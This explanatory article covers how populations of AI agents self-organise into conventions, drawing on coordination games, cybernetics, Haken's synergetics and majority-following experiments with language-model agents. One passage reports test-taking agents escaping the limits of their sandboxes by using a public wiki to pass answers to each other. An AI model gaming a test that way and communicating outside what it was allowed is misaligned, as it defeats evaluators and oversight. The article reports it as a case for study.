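# How populations of AI agents organise themselves into stable patterns that later agents adopt

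## The idea and the notions it rests on

When many AI agents interact, they can develop shared choices, shared wording and divisions of labour that nobody designed. This is an example of self-organisation, in which order forms through interactions among the parts of a system, without an outside or central organiser. A related question is whether agents that later join or replace the original ones adopt the same patterns.

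People do something similar in corridors. Two strangers walking towards each other pass easily if both keep left or both keep right, and get in each other's way otherwise. Researchers writing in the NZ Herald describe how people on a busy street can settle on one side. Each walker learns which side the people around them prefer, one side becomes more common, and in time everyone favours it. The side varies from place to place. The researchers say the English tend to pass on the right and New Zealanders on the left. A new employee in a building where people have kept left for years notices this within a day or two and keeps left as well. The next new employee then sees one more person keeping left.

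The same story, told of AI agents, makes an argument in four steps.

1. Interaction produces order. Agents that respond to one another end up with choices that agree, or fit together, better than if each had chosen alone.
2. Some of that order persists. Certain patterns survive small disturbances, and some outlast the agents that formed them.
3. A persistent pattern is easier to learn and pays better to match. It offers a learner many consistent examples, and an agent that follows it gets on better with the agents that already do.
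4. Newcomers therefore adopt the pattern and strengthen it, since each one that joins adds to the number whom later arrivals will meet.

The first two steps concern a population, a set of agents whose choices can affect one another. The last two concern a single agent arriving in it, and someone could accept the first two steps but doubt the last two. Step 3 also combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. An agent may benefit greatly from matching a private code that is hard to pick up, or gain nothing from following a habit that is easy to see. The "therefore" in step 4 holds only if the newcomer can observe the pattern and has either a reason to go along with it or a tendency to copy.

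If all four steps hold, they form a loop. A pattern that newcomers adopt survives turnover, the replacement of a population's members over time, and is still there when the next newcomers arrive. The pattern need not be a good one. It hardly matters which side of a corridor people use, but a population could settle on a wasteful procedure in the same way.

### The coordination game

Game theorists model the corridor as a pure coordination game. Each of two walkers chooses between two options without knowing what the other will do. Each receives 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first walker's payoff and the second is the second walker's.

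| | Second walker keeps left | Second walker keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First walker keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First walker keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is "pure" because the players' interests coincide completely: in no cell does one gain at the other's expense.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both walkers keep left, each gets 1, and a walker who switched alone would get 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The same is true when both keep right. When one keeps left and the other right, each gets 0 and either could get 1 by switching, so these combinations are not equilibria. *Discussing the game theory of walking/driving in class* (2015), a teacher's note on a lesson about this game, reports that volunteers walking towards each other very quickly reached a matching outcome.

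The payoffs don't determine whether the players settle on left or right. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout the table leaves it unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for left is equally an argument for right. The choice must depend on something else, such as chance, an earlier habit or a slight leaning that the players brought with them.

A little algebra shows how a population's history can determine which side newcomers choose. Let *p* be the share of a population that keeps left, and let a newcomer meet its members at random. Keeping left then yields *p* on average and keeping right yields 1 − *p*. The difference, 2*p* − 1, is left's lead over right. If seven of ten people keep left, the newcomer can expect 0.7 from left and 0.3 from right. If it joins the majority, eight of eleven now keep left, and the next newcomer can expect about 0.73 from left and 0.27 from right.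 If only three of the first ten had kept left, the same reasoning would have led every newcomer to keep right.

When the split is exactly five to five, the newcomer has no reason to prefer either side. This corresponds to a third equilibrium of the two-player game, in which both walkers choose as if tossing a fair coin. Neither can do better against a coin-tosser, but they match only half the time and earn 1/2 each on average. This equilibrium is precarious in a population because even a small lead for one side gives newcomers a reason to prefer it.

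That calculation is the simplest version of steps 3 and 4. It assumes that the newcomer knows *p*, meets everyone equally often, and wants only to match. Kuzmics's *Coordination with independent private values* drops the last assumption. Each pedestrian in it has a private preference about which side to pass on, perhaps because they want to turn into a shop afterwards. "Always pass on the left" and "always pass on the right" are still equilibria. But some of these games also have equilibria in which people sometimes bump into each other, even though another outcome would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. So a population can reach an equilibrium without solving its coordination problem well, or even completely.

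A convention, such as everyone keeping left, is a regularity that each member of a population prefers to follow as long as the others do, even though a different one would also have worked.

### What a language-model agent sees and forgets

Walkers carry their habits from one day to the next. With AI agents this depends on how somebody has built them.

An agent is a running AI system that observes, chooses and acts. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code around it. The harness assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs any tool the output calls for, such as a web browser, and feeds the result back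 to the model for another round.

The model itself stores nothing between rounds. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, where *p* is now the prompt and *a* is the answer. Using the function does not change it. An agent's tenth step can take account of its ninth only because the harness has put a record of the ninth into the prompt for the tenth.

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into a model when it generates text. The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits the size of the context. An agent can therefore respond to what other agents are doing only to the extent that traces of them reach its context. Anything else it appears to know about them comes from training.

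The traces an agent receives from others depend on the set-up. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how one session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can act as a lead and start several teammates. Each teammate receives messages from the others through a mailbox file and can read the project's files, including anything its teammates have written there. A shared list usually shows which tasks are pending, in progress or completed, so a teammate can also see some of the others' choices. However, each teammate has a separate context window, so it learns the reasoning behind a colleague's choice only if the colleague sends it or writes it down. Some of the order in such a team is not self-organised. The lead creates the tasks and may assign them, and where teammates pick their own, a file lock stops two of them from claiming the same one.

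*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes thousands of agents that were taking a timed test inside sandboxes, which are closed-off environments. In June 2026, the agents found that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes, and they began using it to pass questions and answers to one another. They could look for traces of other agents in only two places on the wiki, the page they were editing and a list of the latest edits. No lead assigned anything, and nobody had built the wiki for them.

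Each of those agents ran for about an hour. After the last question, the test system destroyed the sandbox and everything the agent had learned, except what it had written on the wiki. Agents usually lose what they have learned when a session ends, though less abruptly. The notice for Anthropic's developer workshop *Agents that remember* (2026) reads, "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned."

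Developers get round this by adding a memory, a store outside the model from which the harness can put material back into a later context. One example is the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several developers share a group chat, email and documents. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. At the start of a session, the harness gives an agent its identity, tools, current goal, recent chat and memory file. The agent then takes one action at a time. After 40 actions it has to decide what to add to the file, and it condenses the file when it grows too long. One of the agents, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, wrote, "I inherit myself in summary form." These summaries tend to preserve conclusions better than the reasons for them.

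Developers can also store what an agent has learned in the model itself by training it further on new material, which changes the function *f*. Van Duijn and colleagues judge this too slow for most applications that need to remember things as they happen. A memory file can change within minutes, whereas the model usually changes with the next version.

### Three kinds of newcomer

A newcomer is an agent that joins after a pattern has formed. The new employee in the corridor is a different person from the colleagues already there and has habits from elsewhere. An AI newcomer may be much more similar to its predecessors than the employee is to those colleagues, or considerably less similar, and how much we can learn about step 4 from its behaviour depends on that similarity.

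| Newcomer | Underlying model | Memory of earlier runs | Where it can meet the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | Same as the earlier agents | None | Messages, visible choices, shared files |
| Agent with an inherited memory | Usually the same | Notes or summaries | Its own memory, before it has observed anyone |
| New model | Different | None, unless it receives the old notes | Messages, visible choices, shared files and any notes |

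A newly started teammate in Claude Code is a fresh copy when it runs on the same model as the lead. It loads the project's standing instructions and receives an opening message, but it does not receive the lead's conversation history. Because fresh copies share a model with the agents already present, they may make the same choice without having noticed anyone else's. Agreement alone therefore does not show that a newcomer has adopted anything. One would also want to know what the same model chooses when no other agents are present.

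An agent that starts with inherited memory has, in a sense, already begun to adopt the pattern. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports a talk by Clement Pang, who helped build a system for running many agents, in which a long-running agent "retires" when its context is filling up. A fresh agent starts, the two share knowledge, and the old one signs off. An agent can also inherit memory drawn from a whole group. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises what agents remember. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) lists "workflows that agents converge on" among the patterns this process picks out. Later agents can therefore start with a way of working that arose among earlier ones. This is a strong channel for step 4, but it is a designed one, and developers can choose to review the changes before they take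 effect.

A new model is the hardest test of the argument because its training may have given it different leanings. If it adopts the existing pattern, a shared disposition is a less likely explanation. New models routinely join existing groups. The AI Village grew from four agents to 27, and models from different developers work there together. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company moved its agents to a further-trained version of their model while they were still working.

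### Why the question has become practical

That job also gives an idea of the scale. On September 8, 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on the problem took 2.7 million messages. No person could have followed the messages as they were sent, so any habits of communication or division of labour that formed among the agents would have formed largely unobserved. But OpenAI's staff also divided the agents into groups, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used another AI system to gather the most useful insights and pass them between groups. Order in such a population is likely to be a mixture of what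 people arranged and what the agents worked out among themselves, and separating the two takes some care.

Far larger numbers are physically possible. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (October 2026), Li and Bye estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, counting each continuously running session as one agent. This is the most the hardware could support, and Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough demand to reach it. A hundred million sessions would also not form a single population, because agents that never see one another's messages, choices or files cannot settle on anything together.

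## What self-organisation is

Agents that never interact can still give the same answer if they run on the same model. Whether that counts as self-organisation depends on the definition, which researchers have argued over since the 1940s. The definition in *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) requires that an observer perceive the pattern and that no central authority, even one among the components, impose it.

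### Ashby, von Foerster and Prigogine

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby brought the term "self-organisation" into science in 1947. Cosma Shalizi's *Self-Organization* (1997) traces the idea back to Descartes, who suggested that the ordinary laws of nature tend to produce order by themselves.

Ashby started from equilibrium, a state that a system stays in once it gets there. Most of a system's possible states are not equilibria, so a system that moves to an equilibrium leaves many states behind and keeps to a few. Ashby called this a selection, in a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web quotes. Applying the idea to the brain, Ashby (1947) argued that if the connections in the cerebral cortex can change in many ways, the changes must lead to more and more states of equilibrium, and that this process is largely irreversible.

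*Complexity and Information* (2012) recounts Ashby's remark that one can describe any dynamical system as self-organising. Such systems tend towards attractors, the states they return to after small disturbances, so one need only call those states "organised". This definition resembles step 2 of the argument about AI agents, that some order persists, but it is too broad because it includes even a marble coming to rest in a bowl.

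By 1962 Ashby was arguing that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself. Shalizi summarises his reasoning in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby took a system's organisation to be the rule that leads from its present state to its next one, so a self-organising system would have to change its own rule. If the change depends on the system's state, it is part of a longer rule that has not changed. If the change depends on something outside, the system has not changed its rule alone. If we then count the outside thing as part of the system, we again have a longer rule that has not changed.

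The argument fits language-model agents fairly well. When a group of agents settles on a convention, the function *f*(*p*) → *a* stays the same and only the text in their contexts changes, so by Ashby's standard nothing has organised itself. But Shalizi remarks that most people mean something else by "self-organisation", and Ashby himself allowed a weaker sense in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), in which separate parts become connected. For AI agents, it is more useful to look for order in what they choose and write than in the function that produces it.

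In a 1959 talk that later opened a collection of his essays, von Foerster (2003) argued that no isolated system can organise itself, because a system gains order only at the expense of its surroundings. He measured order by redundancy:

*R* = 1 − *H*/*H*ₘ

Here *H* is the entropy of the system, the uncertainty about what state its parts are in, and *H*ₘ is the greatest entropy those parts could have. A system organises itself while *R* is rising. Suppose ten agents each choose left or right. If they each decide by a fair coin toss, *H* and *H*ₘ are both 10 bits (one bit is the uncertainty of one fair toss), and *R* is 0. If all ten always make the same choice, with left and right equally likely, the only uncertainty is which side they choose, so *H* is 1 bit and *R* is 0.9.

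*R* can also rise because the system grows. If ten newcomers join and match the others, *H* is still 1 bit but *H*ₘ is now 20, so *R* rises to 0.95. Von Foerster saw that this works only when newcomers fit the existing order, and he imagined a demon at the entrance who admits only those that do. Nothing screens newcomers in step 4, so their conformity needs another explanation.

Von Foerster also thought that disorder could help to produce order. He described putting small cubes with magnetised faces in a box and shaking it. If every face has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel one another and nothing much happens. If the three faces meeting at one corner have one polarity and the other three have the opposite polarity, the cubes form an elaborate structure. The shaking supplies energy but no instructions, so he called the principle "order from noise". The structure depends on the cubes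 touching one another and on the magnetism the experimenter gave them. Training similarly gives AI agents dispositions that affect which patterns they can form together.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine used the term "dissipative structures" for ordered patterns that need a continuous supply of energy or matter. For example, a thin layer of liquid stays still when heated gently from below, but with enough heat it turns over in regular rolls, which disappear when the heating stops. As Gershenson and Heylighen explain in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, such systems maintain their order by taking in energy or matter with low entropy and giving off the entropy they generate as heat.

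### Haken's swimming pool

The physicist Hermann Haken developed a general theory of how many parts come to act together, which he called synergetics. A standard example is the laser, in which a single coherent oscillation emerges from many incoherent ones (Hutt, *Synergetics*). Haken (2017) uses a swimming pool to explain the theory in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*

When there are few people in a swimming pool, they swim in various directions, more or less independently. As more people get in, they obstruct one another. Above a critical density, a few of them begin to swim in circles, others join, and eventually everyone is circling, although nobody gave an order. Anyone who gets in after that has to join the motion.

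Density is the control parameter here, a condition that can take the system from disorder to order when it changes. For AI agents, the control parameter might be the size of the group or how strongly each agent follows the majority. The pool's staff may control the density by limiting how many people they let in, without telling anyone which way to swim. At the critical density, the disordered state becomes unstable, and a few people who happen to start circling can set off the shift to order.

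Haken pictures the instability as a ball in a valley. The bottom of the valley is the disordered state, and random kicks push the ball about. As the density rises, the valley flattens, so the same kicks carry the ball further from the middle. Then two new valleys form, one for clockwise and one for anticlockwise swimming, and the ball settles in one. Nothing in the pool favours either direction, so small chance events determine the direction, as they can in the corridor.

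An order parameter summarises the collective state. For the pool, it could be a single number, the share of people swimming clockwise minus the share swimming anticlockwise, which is near 0 when the pool is disordered and near 1 or −1 when everyone circles in the same direction. Haken says the order parameter also "prescribes" what the individuals do. Under his slaving principle, one or a few order parameters determine the behaviour of the many parts. But the swimmers also produce the current that carries them, and Haken calls this mutual dependence circular causality.

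### Slow patterns and fast members

The slaving principle relies on a difference in speed. Haken writes that after a disturbance, the parts react quickly and the order parameter slowly. Changing the order parameter changes what the parts do, but changing one part, or a minority of them, has practically no effect on the order parameter.

A model much simpler than Haken's shows how this can happen. Let *x*ᵢ be the speed at which swimmer *i* circles the pool, with clockwise positive, and let *m* be the average speed of all the swimmers. Each swimmer adjusts towards the average:

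d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −(*x*ᵢ − *m*)/τ

A swimmer's difference from the average shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size after a time τ, which is a constant. The average itself does not change, because the right-hand sides cancel when you add up the equations for all the swimmers. If one swimmer in a hundred suddenly goes faster by 1 metre per second, the average rises by only 0.01 metres per second, and that swimmer soon slows to match the rest.

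The same model shows that following the others is not enough to preserve a pattern. If someone who starts from rest replaces one of the hundred swimmers, the average falls by 1 per cent. After a hundred such replacements, with time for everyone to adjust between them, the average is a little over a third of what it was, even though every newcomer has conformed. Haken's pool is different because the crowding that started the circling is still present and restores it.

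The speeds may not always be far enough apart for slaving to work. Kelso, Ding and Schöner raise this doubt about living systems in *Dynamic Pattern Formation*. Nerve cells take about 10 milliseconds to combine their inputs, and a reaction that may involve the whole body takes about 100, only ten times as long. For AI agents, the difference in speeds depends on the set-up. What the test-taking agents wrote on the public wiki could outlast them, but the habits of a group that exists only for a single conversation last no longer than its members.

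Haken and Portugali (2020) apply the idea to language in *The Slaving Principle, Circular Causality and the City*. A baby is born among people who speak a certain language, learns it and carries it on. The language outlasts its individual speakers and directs them, and they keep it in existence by speaking it. The baby's survival also depends on the language, so it has a strong reason to learn it. This is close to the whole four-step argument, but an AI newcomer is more like an immigrant than a baby because it arrives with languages and habits from its training.

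Haken and Portugali measure the strength of a language by its number of speakers. Suppose *q*₁ people speak one language, *q*₂ speak another, and nobody speaks both:

d*q*₁/d*t* = λ₁*q*₁ − γ₁*q*₁(*q*₁ + *q*₂)

d*q*₂/d*t* = λ₂*q*₂ − γ₂*q*₂(*q*₁ + *q*₂)

Each λ sets how fast a language gains speakers, and each γ sets how strongly the limited population holds that language back. Both languages can last only if the total *q*₁ + *q*₂ settles at both λ₁/γ₁ and λ₂/γ₂, which requires the two ratios to be equal. Otherwise, the language with the smaller ratio dies out. Haken and Portugali conclude that languages rarely coexist unless they have separate niches, such as different territories, or one language for science and a dialect for home. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody is bilingual. An AI agent could follow one convention in one project and another in the next, so the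 model is a poor guide to how many conventions a population of agents can keep.

### Objections to "enslavement"

Many sociologists have criticised Haken's talk of enslavement because people are free in their decisions. Haken replies that enslavement varies in strength. It is hard to swim against everyone else in a packed pool, but a concertgoer can easily stop clapping in time with the audience. This is a fair answer, but it makes the principle less informative, because somebody still has to measure how strongly the members follow the pattern in each case. Haken and Portugali also point to a similar idea in sociology, Anthony Giddens's description of social structure as both the medium and the outcome of what people do.

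Gershenson and Heylighen reject the idea that one level of a system can cause changes in another. They argue that the current and the swimmers are the same thing described in two ways, so the two can be correlated, but neither can cause the other. A swimmer feels the water and the people nearby, not the average for the pool. With AI agents, this is a reason to check what reached each agent's context, which might be one neighbour's message or a count of everybody's choices.

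Shalizi is harsher. He credits Haken with encouraging research in the 1970s and early 1980s, but thinks Haken's books have repeated a handful of ideas that apply to little beyond the original examples. Haken himself warned that the order parameter is "seductive because of its seeming generality". Haken's vocabulary is useful for describing agents, but researchers would have to find a critical value and measure what happens on either side of it to show that a population behaves like the pool.

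### How much depends on the observer

Gershenson and Heylighen treat self-organisation as a way of looking at systems, not a class of systems. They support this with a calculation about a system with four possible states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. Their states are abstract, but we can read the letter as an agent's answer to a question and the number as which of two wordings it uses. The probabilities of the four states change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy, in bits, is *H* = −Σ *P*(*s*) log₂ *P*(*s*), summed over whichever states the observer distinguishes.

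| What the observer records | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and wording | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| Answer only | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Wording only | 0.72 | 1.00 |

An observer who records only the answers sees the agents become slightly more ordered, while an observer who records the wordings, with or without the answers, sees them become less ordered.

Gershenson and Heylighen don't think this makes the order imaginary. They recommend using the description that makes the system's behaviour easiest to predict. In an experiment with agents, it would also help to decide in advance which feature to measure, because given enough features, some will become more ordered by chance.

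Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, look for a more objective measure. They ask how much information about a system's past is needed to predict its future as well as possible. They group together pasts that give the same probabilities for the future, and define the statistical complexity, *C*, as the information needed to say which group the actual past belongs to. A system has organised itself if *C* has risen and outside agents did not cause all of the rise. They reject falling entropy as the test because living organisms are highly organised without ever being in a low-entropy state.

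They tried this on simulated grids of 300 by 300 cells in four colours. A cell moves to the next colour in a cycle if enough of its neighbours already have it. They ran 30 simulations from random starting colours for each threshold from one neighbour to four. *C* climbed to a plateau every time. It ended highest with a threshold of two, which produces rotating spirals, the pattern that also looks most organised.

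*C* is 0 when every cell is random, but it is also 0 when every cell has the same unchanging colour, because then there is nothing to find out. A population that goes from choosing sides at random to all keeping left would therefore start and finish at 0. (If we pool many populations, half of which end up on each side, *C* is 1 bit, because we can learn from a population's past which side it is on.) So *C* suits turn-taking or a division of labour better than a shared choice, for which von Foerster's *R* is the more natural measure.

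### Emergence and design

Shalizi insists that self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other, though people often use the words interchangeably. UFZ's *Definition Self-Organisation* defines an emergent property as one that we cannot understand by examining the components in isolation. Gas in a sealed box has a temperature, which no single molecule has, but the gas need not be getting more organised. Two agents that agree to take half a task list each have become more organised, and we can explain the result completely from their messages.

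Self-organisation differs from design in where the pattern comes from. Haken's *Self-organization of brain function* (2008) contrasts the growth of a plant with the making of a sculpture, and excludes only "specific interference" from outside a self-organising system. Lancaster University's *Self-organization* explains that external conditions may change, but they do not specify what in the system should change. Developers can build and connect agents without deciding what the agents will agree on, just as a gardener waters a plant without deciding where each leaf goes. Gershenson and Heylighen recommend this approach for complex systems whose problems the designer cannot foresee.

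### Four cases

Copies of one model can agree often without ever interacting. If each chooses left with probability 0.9, two of them will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50 per cent for two coin-tossers. For ten such copies, von Foerster's *R* is about 0.53 from the start and never rises. The agreement comes from their common training. It is not self-organisation, because the copies lack the interaction that Kelso and colleagues make a precondition of pattern formation.

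Comparing many separate populations can show whether agents agree because of common training or because they interact. If training alone gives each agent a 90 per cent chance of choosing left, about nine agents in ten will choose left in every population. If the agents have no initial preference but interact, some populations may end up entirely on the left and others entirely on the right. Training and interaction can also work together. If agents choose left 55 per cent of the time when alone, but groups of them nearly always end up unanimously on the left, then training set the direction and interaction produced most of the agreement.

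An orchestrator, an agent that directs the others, is harder to classify because the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The test in *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) is whether the process that causes the organisation is internal to the system, and an orchestrator could be. But the definition in *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* excludes a central authority even among the components. That rule is better here, because otherwise any company with a chief executive would count as self-organised. If an orchestrator tells the other agents to report results in a table, the use of tables is not self-organised, but any abbreviations the agents develop among themselves while filling in the tables are. Heylighen observes in *The Science of Self-Organization and Adaptivity* that self-organised patterns tend to be robust because they are spread over many parts, so a useful check is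 to remove the orchestrator and see which patterns remain.

Whether a public leaderboard produces self-organisation depends on what determines the ranking. If an outside organiser fixed the ranking in advance, the agents are all reading the same instruction, and the order comes from outside. If the board counts the agents' own choices, each choice alters what the next agent sees, so the agents interact through the board. This counts as self-organisation, though not under UFZ's stricter definition, which allows the parts only local information and no reference to the global pattern. Agents can read that pattern from a board that displays everyone's choices, which makes the board practically an order parameter.

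Many real leaderboards fall in between, because the agents produce the solutions but somebody else's rule scores them. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* says there is no obvious way yet to tell how much of a rise in complexity comes from structured input and how much from the system's own dynamics. Shalizi and colleagues suggest replacing the input with statistically similar noise to see how much of the rise disappears. For a leaderboard, one could shuffle the rankings, or freeze them so they no longer respond to what the agents do. If the agents converge just as much with a frozen board, their influence on one another was not needed for the convergence.

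Agents that agree only after exchanging messages are the clearest case of self-organisation, provided that none of them is in charge and the messages caused the agreement. The messages may not be the cause, since agents working on a sum may reach the same answer simply because they have had longer to think. A fair comparison would give other agents the same number of rounds without messages. If these agents stay divided while those that exchange messages converge, the agreement came from the interaction.

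## How a population of agents settles on one choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025) that groups of AI agents choosing between two meaningless options have a critical value, like the density in Haken's swimming pool. Science Advances published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

### An experiment with two letters

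Each agent starts with one of two opinions, the letter "k" or the letter "z", which the researchers assign at random so that half the group holds each. At every step, a program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the other agents, each with a meaningless name such as "X7v" and its current opinion. The prompt describes them as "your friends" and tells the agent to reply with the opinion it wants to support. The reply becomes the agent's new opinion.

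The prompt contains no instruction to agree and no offer of a reward. The agents have no memory of earlier steps, and the list leaves out each agent's own current opinion, so they cannot stick to a choice out of habit.

The agents could still agree because of a bias they share from training. Language models choosing between "yes" and "no" lean heavily towards "yes", and many slightly prefer one letter over another. To prevent this from affecting the result, the researchers kept randomly swapping which letter stood for which option. An agent that always answered "k" would support each option about equally often, so shared training could not produce agreement without interaction.

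The collective opinion, *m*, summarises the state of the group:

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋)/*N*

Here *N*₊ agents support the first option, *N*₋ support the second, and *N* is the total. If 35 of 50 agents support the first option, *m* is 0.4. It is 0 when the agents are evenly split, 1 when they all support the first option, and −1 when they all support the second.

The study covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, within about ten turns per agent. Agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Those running on Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement, but the runs ended before they reached it.

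### The majority force

The researchers then measured how often an agent chose the first option at each value of *m*. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities, the results lay close to one formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

*P*(*m*) is the probability that the agent chooses the first option, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Only β, the majority force, differs between models. The table gives the probabilities for four values of β.

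| Share of the group supporting the first option | β = 0 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% | 65% | 77% |
| 80% | 50% | 72% | 86% | 97% |
| 100% | 50% | 83% | 95% | 99.8% |

An agent with β = 0 ignores the others. With β = 0.8, it favours the majority, but too weakly to sustain it. When 60 per cent of the group support an option, agents with this β choose it only 58 per cent of the time, so the majority shrinks. With β = 1.5, they choose it 65 per cent of the time, and the majority grows.

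To find where the growth stops, count the first option as +1 and the second as −1. An agent picked at random has an old opinion that averages *m*. Its new opinion is +1 with probability *P*(*m*) and −1 otherwise, which averages 2*P*(*m*) − 1, or tanh(β*m*). If we measure time so that each agent has one turn per unit on average, the collective opinion changes at the rate

d*m*/d*t* = tanh(β*m*) − *m*

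It stops changing, apart from random fluctuations, at a value *m*\* for which

*m*\* = tanh(β*m*\*)

An even split, *m*\* = 0, always satisfies this equation, but it may not be stable. When *m* is small, tanh(β*m*) is nearly β*m*, so the rate of change is about (β − 1)*m*. A small lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. With β = 0.8, the even split is the only solution, so the group never settles on one choice. With β = 1.5, there are two more solutions, at about 0.86 and −0.86, so roughly 93 agents in 100 end up on the same side. Chance determines which side they choose, as in the corridor.

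### Three regimes borrowed from magnetism

Physicists already knew this formula from the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet. In that model, many spins each point up or down. Each spin tends to line up with the average of the others, while heat flips them at random. In a hot magnet, the spins point both ways and cancel out. Below a critical temperature, most of them point the same way. The majority force β corresponds to the inverse of the temperature, so a population with a high β behaves like a cold magnet.

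The Curie-Weiss model is a simplification of a real magnet, in which atoms interact mainly with their neighbours. It suits this experiment better, because each agent sees all the others. Results about the model also hold for any group of agents that follow the formula, though this does not mean that anything like heat is at work in a language model. In Haken's terms, *m* is the order parameter and β is a control parameter with a critical value of 1.

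A majority of 93 per cent is still not unanimity. De Marzo and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- If β is below 1, the group stays close to an even split.
- If β is between 1 and about (ln *N*)/2, where ln is the natural logarithm, most agents support the same option but some are always out of step.
- If β is above about (ln *N*)/2, the group soon becomes unanimous.

At the upper boundary, ordinary fluctuations of *m* around *m*\* become large enough to reach 1. Counting the agents in the minority gives the same boundary. When β is well above 1, *m*\* is approximately 1 − 2e^(−2β), so the expected number of agents in the minority is *N*e^(−2β), which falls to one when β = (ln *N*)/2. The boundary is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, so agents in a larger group must follow the majority more strongly to reach full agreement.

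Below that boundary, unanimity needs every remaining dissenter to come round at once. With β = 1.5, each agent has about a 7 per cent chance of being in the minority at any moment. If we treat the agents as independent, 50 of them will all agree about 3 per cent of the time. For 1,000 agents the chance is around one in 10³¹. The time a group needs to become unanimous therefore grows exponentially with its size in the middle regime, but only logarithmically in the top one. (How long unanimity then lasts is a different calculation.)

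### The critical group size

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew. The boundary for unanimity rises with group size, so the two eventually cross. De Marzo and colleagues call the crossing point the critical group size.

| Model | Approximate critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not reached at 1,000 |

A separate experiment illustrates the limit. The researchers started with 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B and gave them about ten turns each. If the agents did not all agree, the group split into its two camps, and each camp repeated the process. Large groups kept splitting, while smaller ones held together, including one of 25 agents that quickly became unanimous.

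These numbers are rough, especially the larger ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the direct check on how long agreement takes used only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. Llama 3 70B followed a very different curve with two of the five prompt wordings that the researchers tried, so its limit of about 30 depends on the prompt as well as the model.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships a person can maintain. They put it at about 200, while a press release on AlphaGalileo gives 150 to 200. The number comes from research on primates, which found that species with a relatively larger neocortex live in larger groups. Similarly, the models' critical size rose roughly exponentially with their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

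I would not put much weight on the claim that some models go "beyond human scale".

The human figure counts relationships and does not come from people doing the same task. The critical size is how many entries a list can have before its readers fail to agree on a letter, and no member of a large informal group of people has such a list. People can also share an arbitrary choice in far greater numbers, as the speakers of any major language do, because each of them only has to match the people they meet. The ranking of the models is more informative, since they all did the same task.

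### Newer models and narrow majorities

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the fall in β may not apply to their successors. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, in much the same way. For three of them (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini), the majority force stayed level or rose slightly as the group size increased from 20 to 500.

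The comparison is not exact, because this study replaced the letters with 100 pairs of meaningful options, from "cats" and "dogs" to "gun control" and "gun rights". Models have preferences between these, so the formula needs a second number, the bias *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

A positive *h* favours the first option. Suppose β is 1.5 and *h* is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first option 57 per cent of the time, but a group that starts evenly split typically ends up with about 95 per cent support for it, because the majority force amplifies the slight leaning created by the bias. A group that starts with a large enough majority for the other option may keep that majority instead, which is one way for agents to reach a harmful consensus.

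Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, suggests that β fell among the older models because they are bad at perceiving narrow majorities in long lists. Itkin gave six models the original prompt. A majority of three to one persuaded the agents at every group size, and only narrow majorities lost influence as the list grew. When Itkin added the exact count for each side to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force no longer fell with group size.

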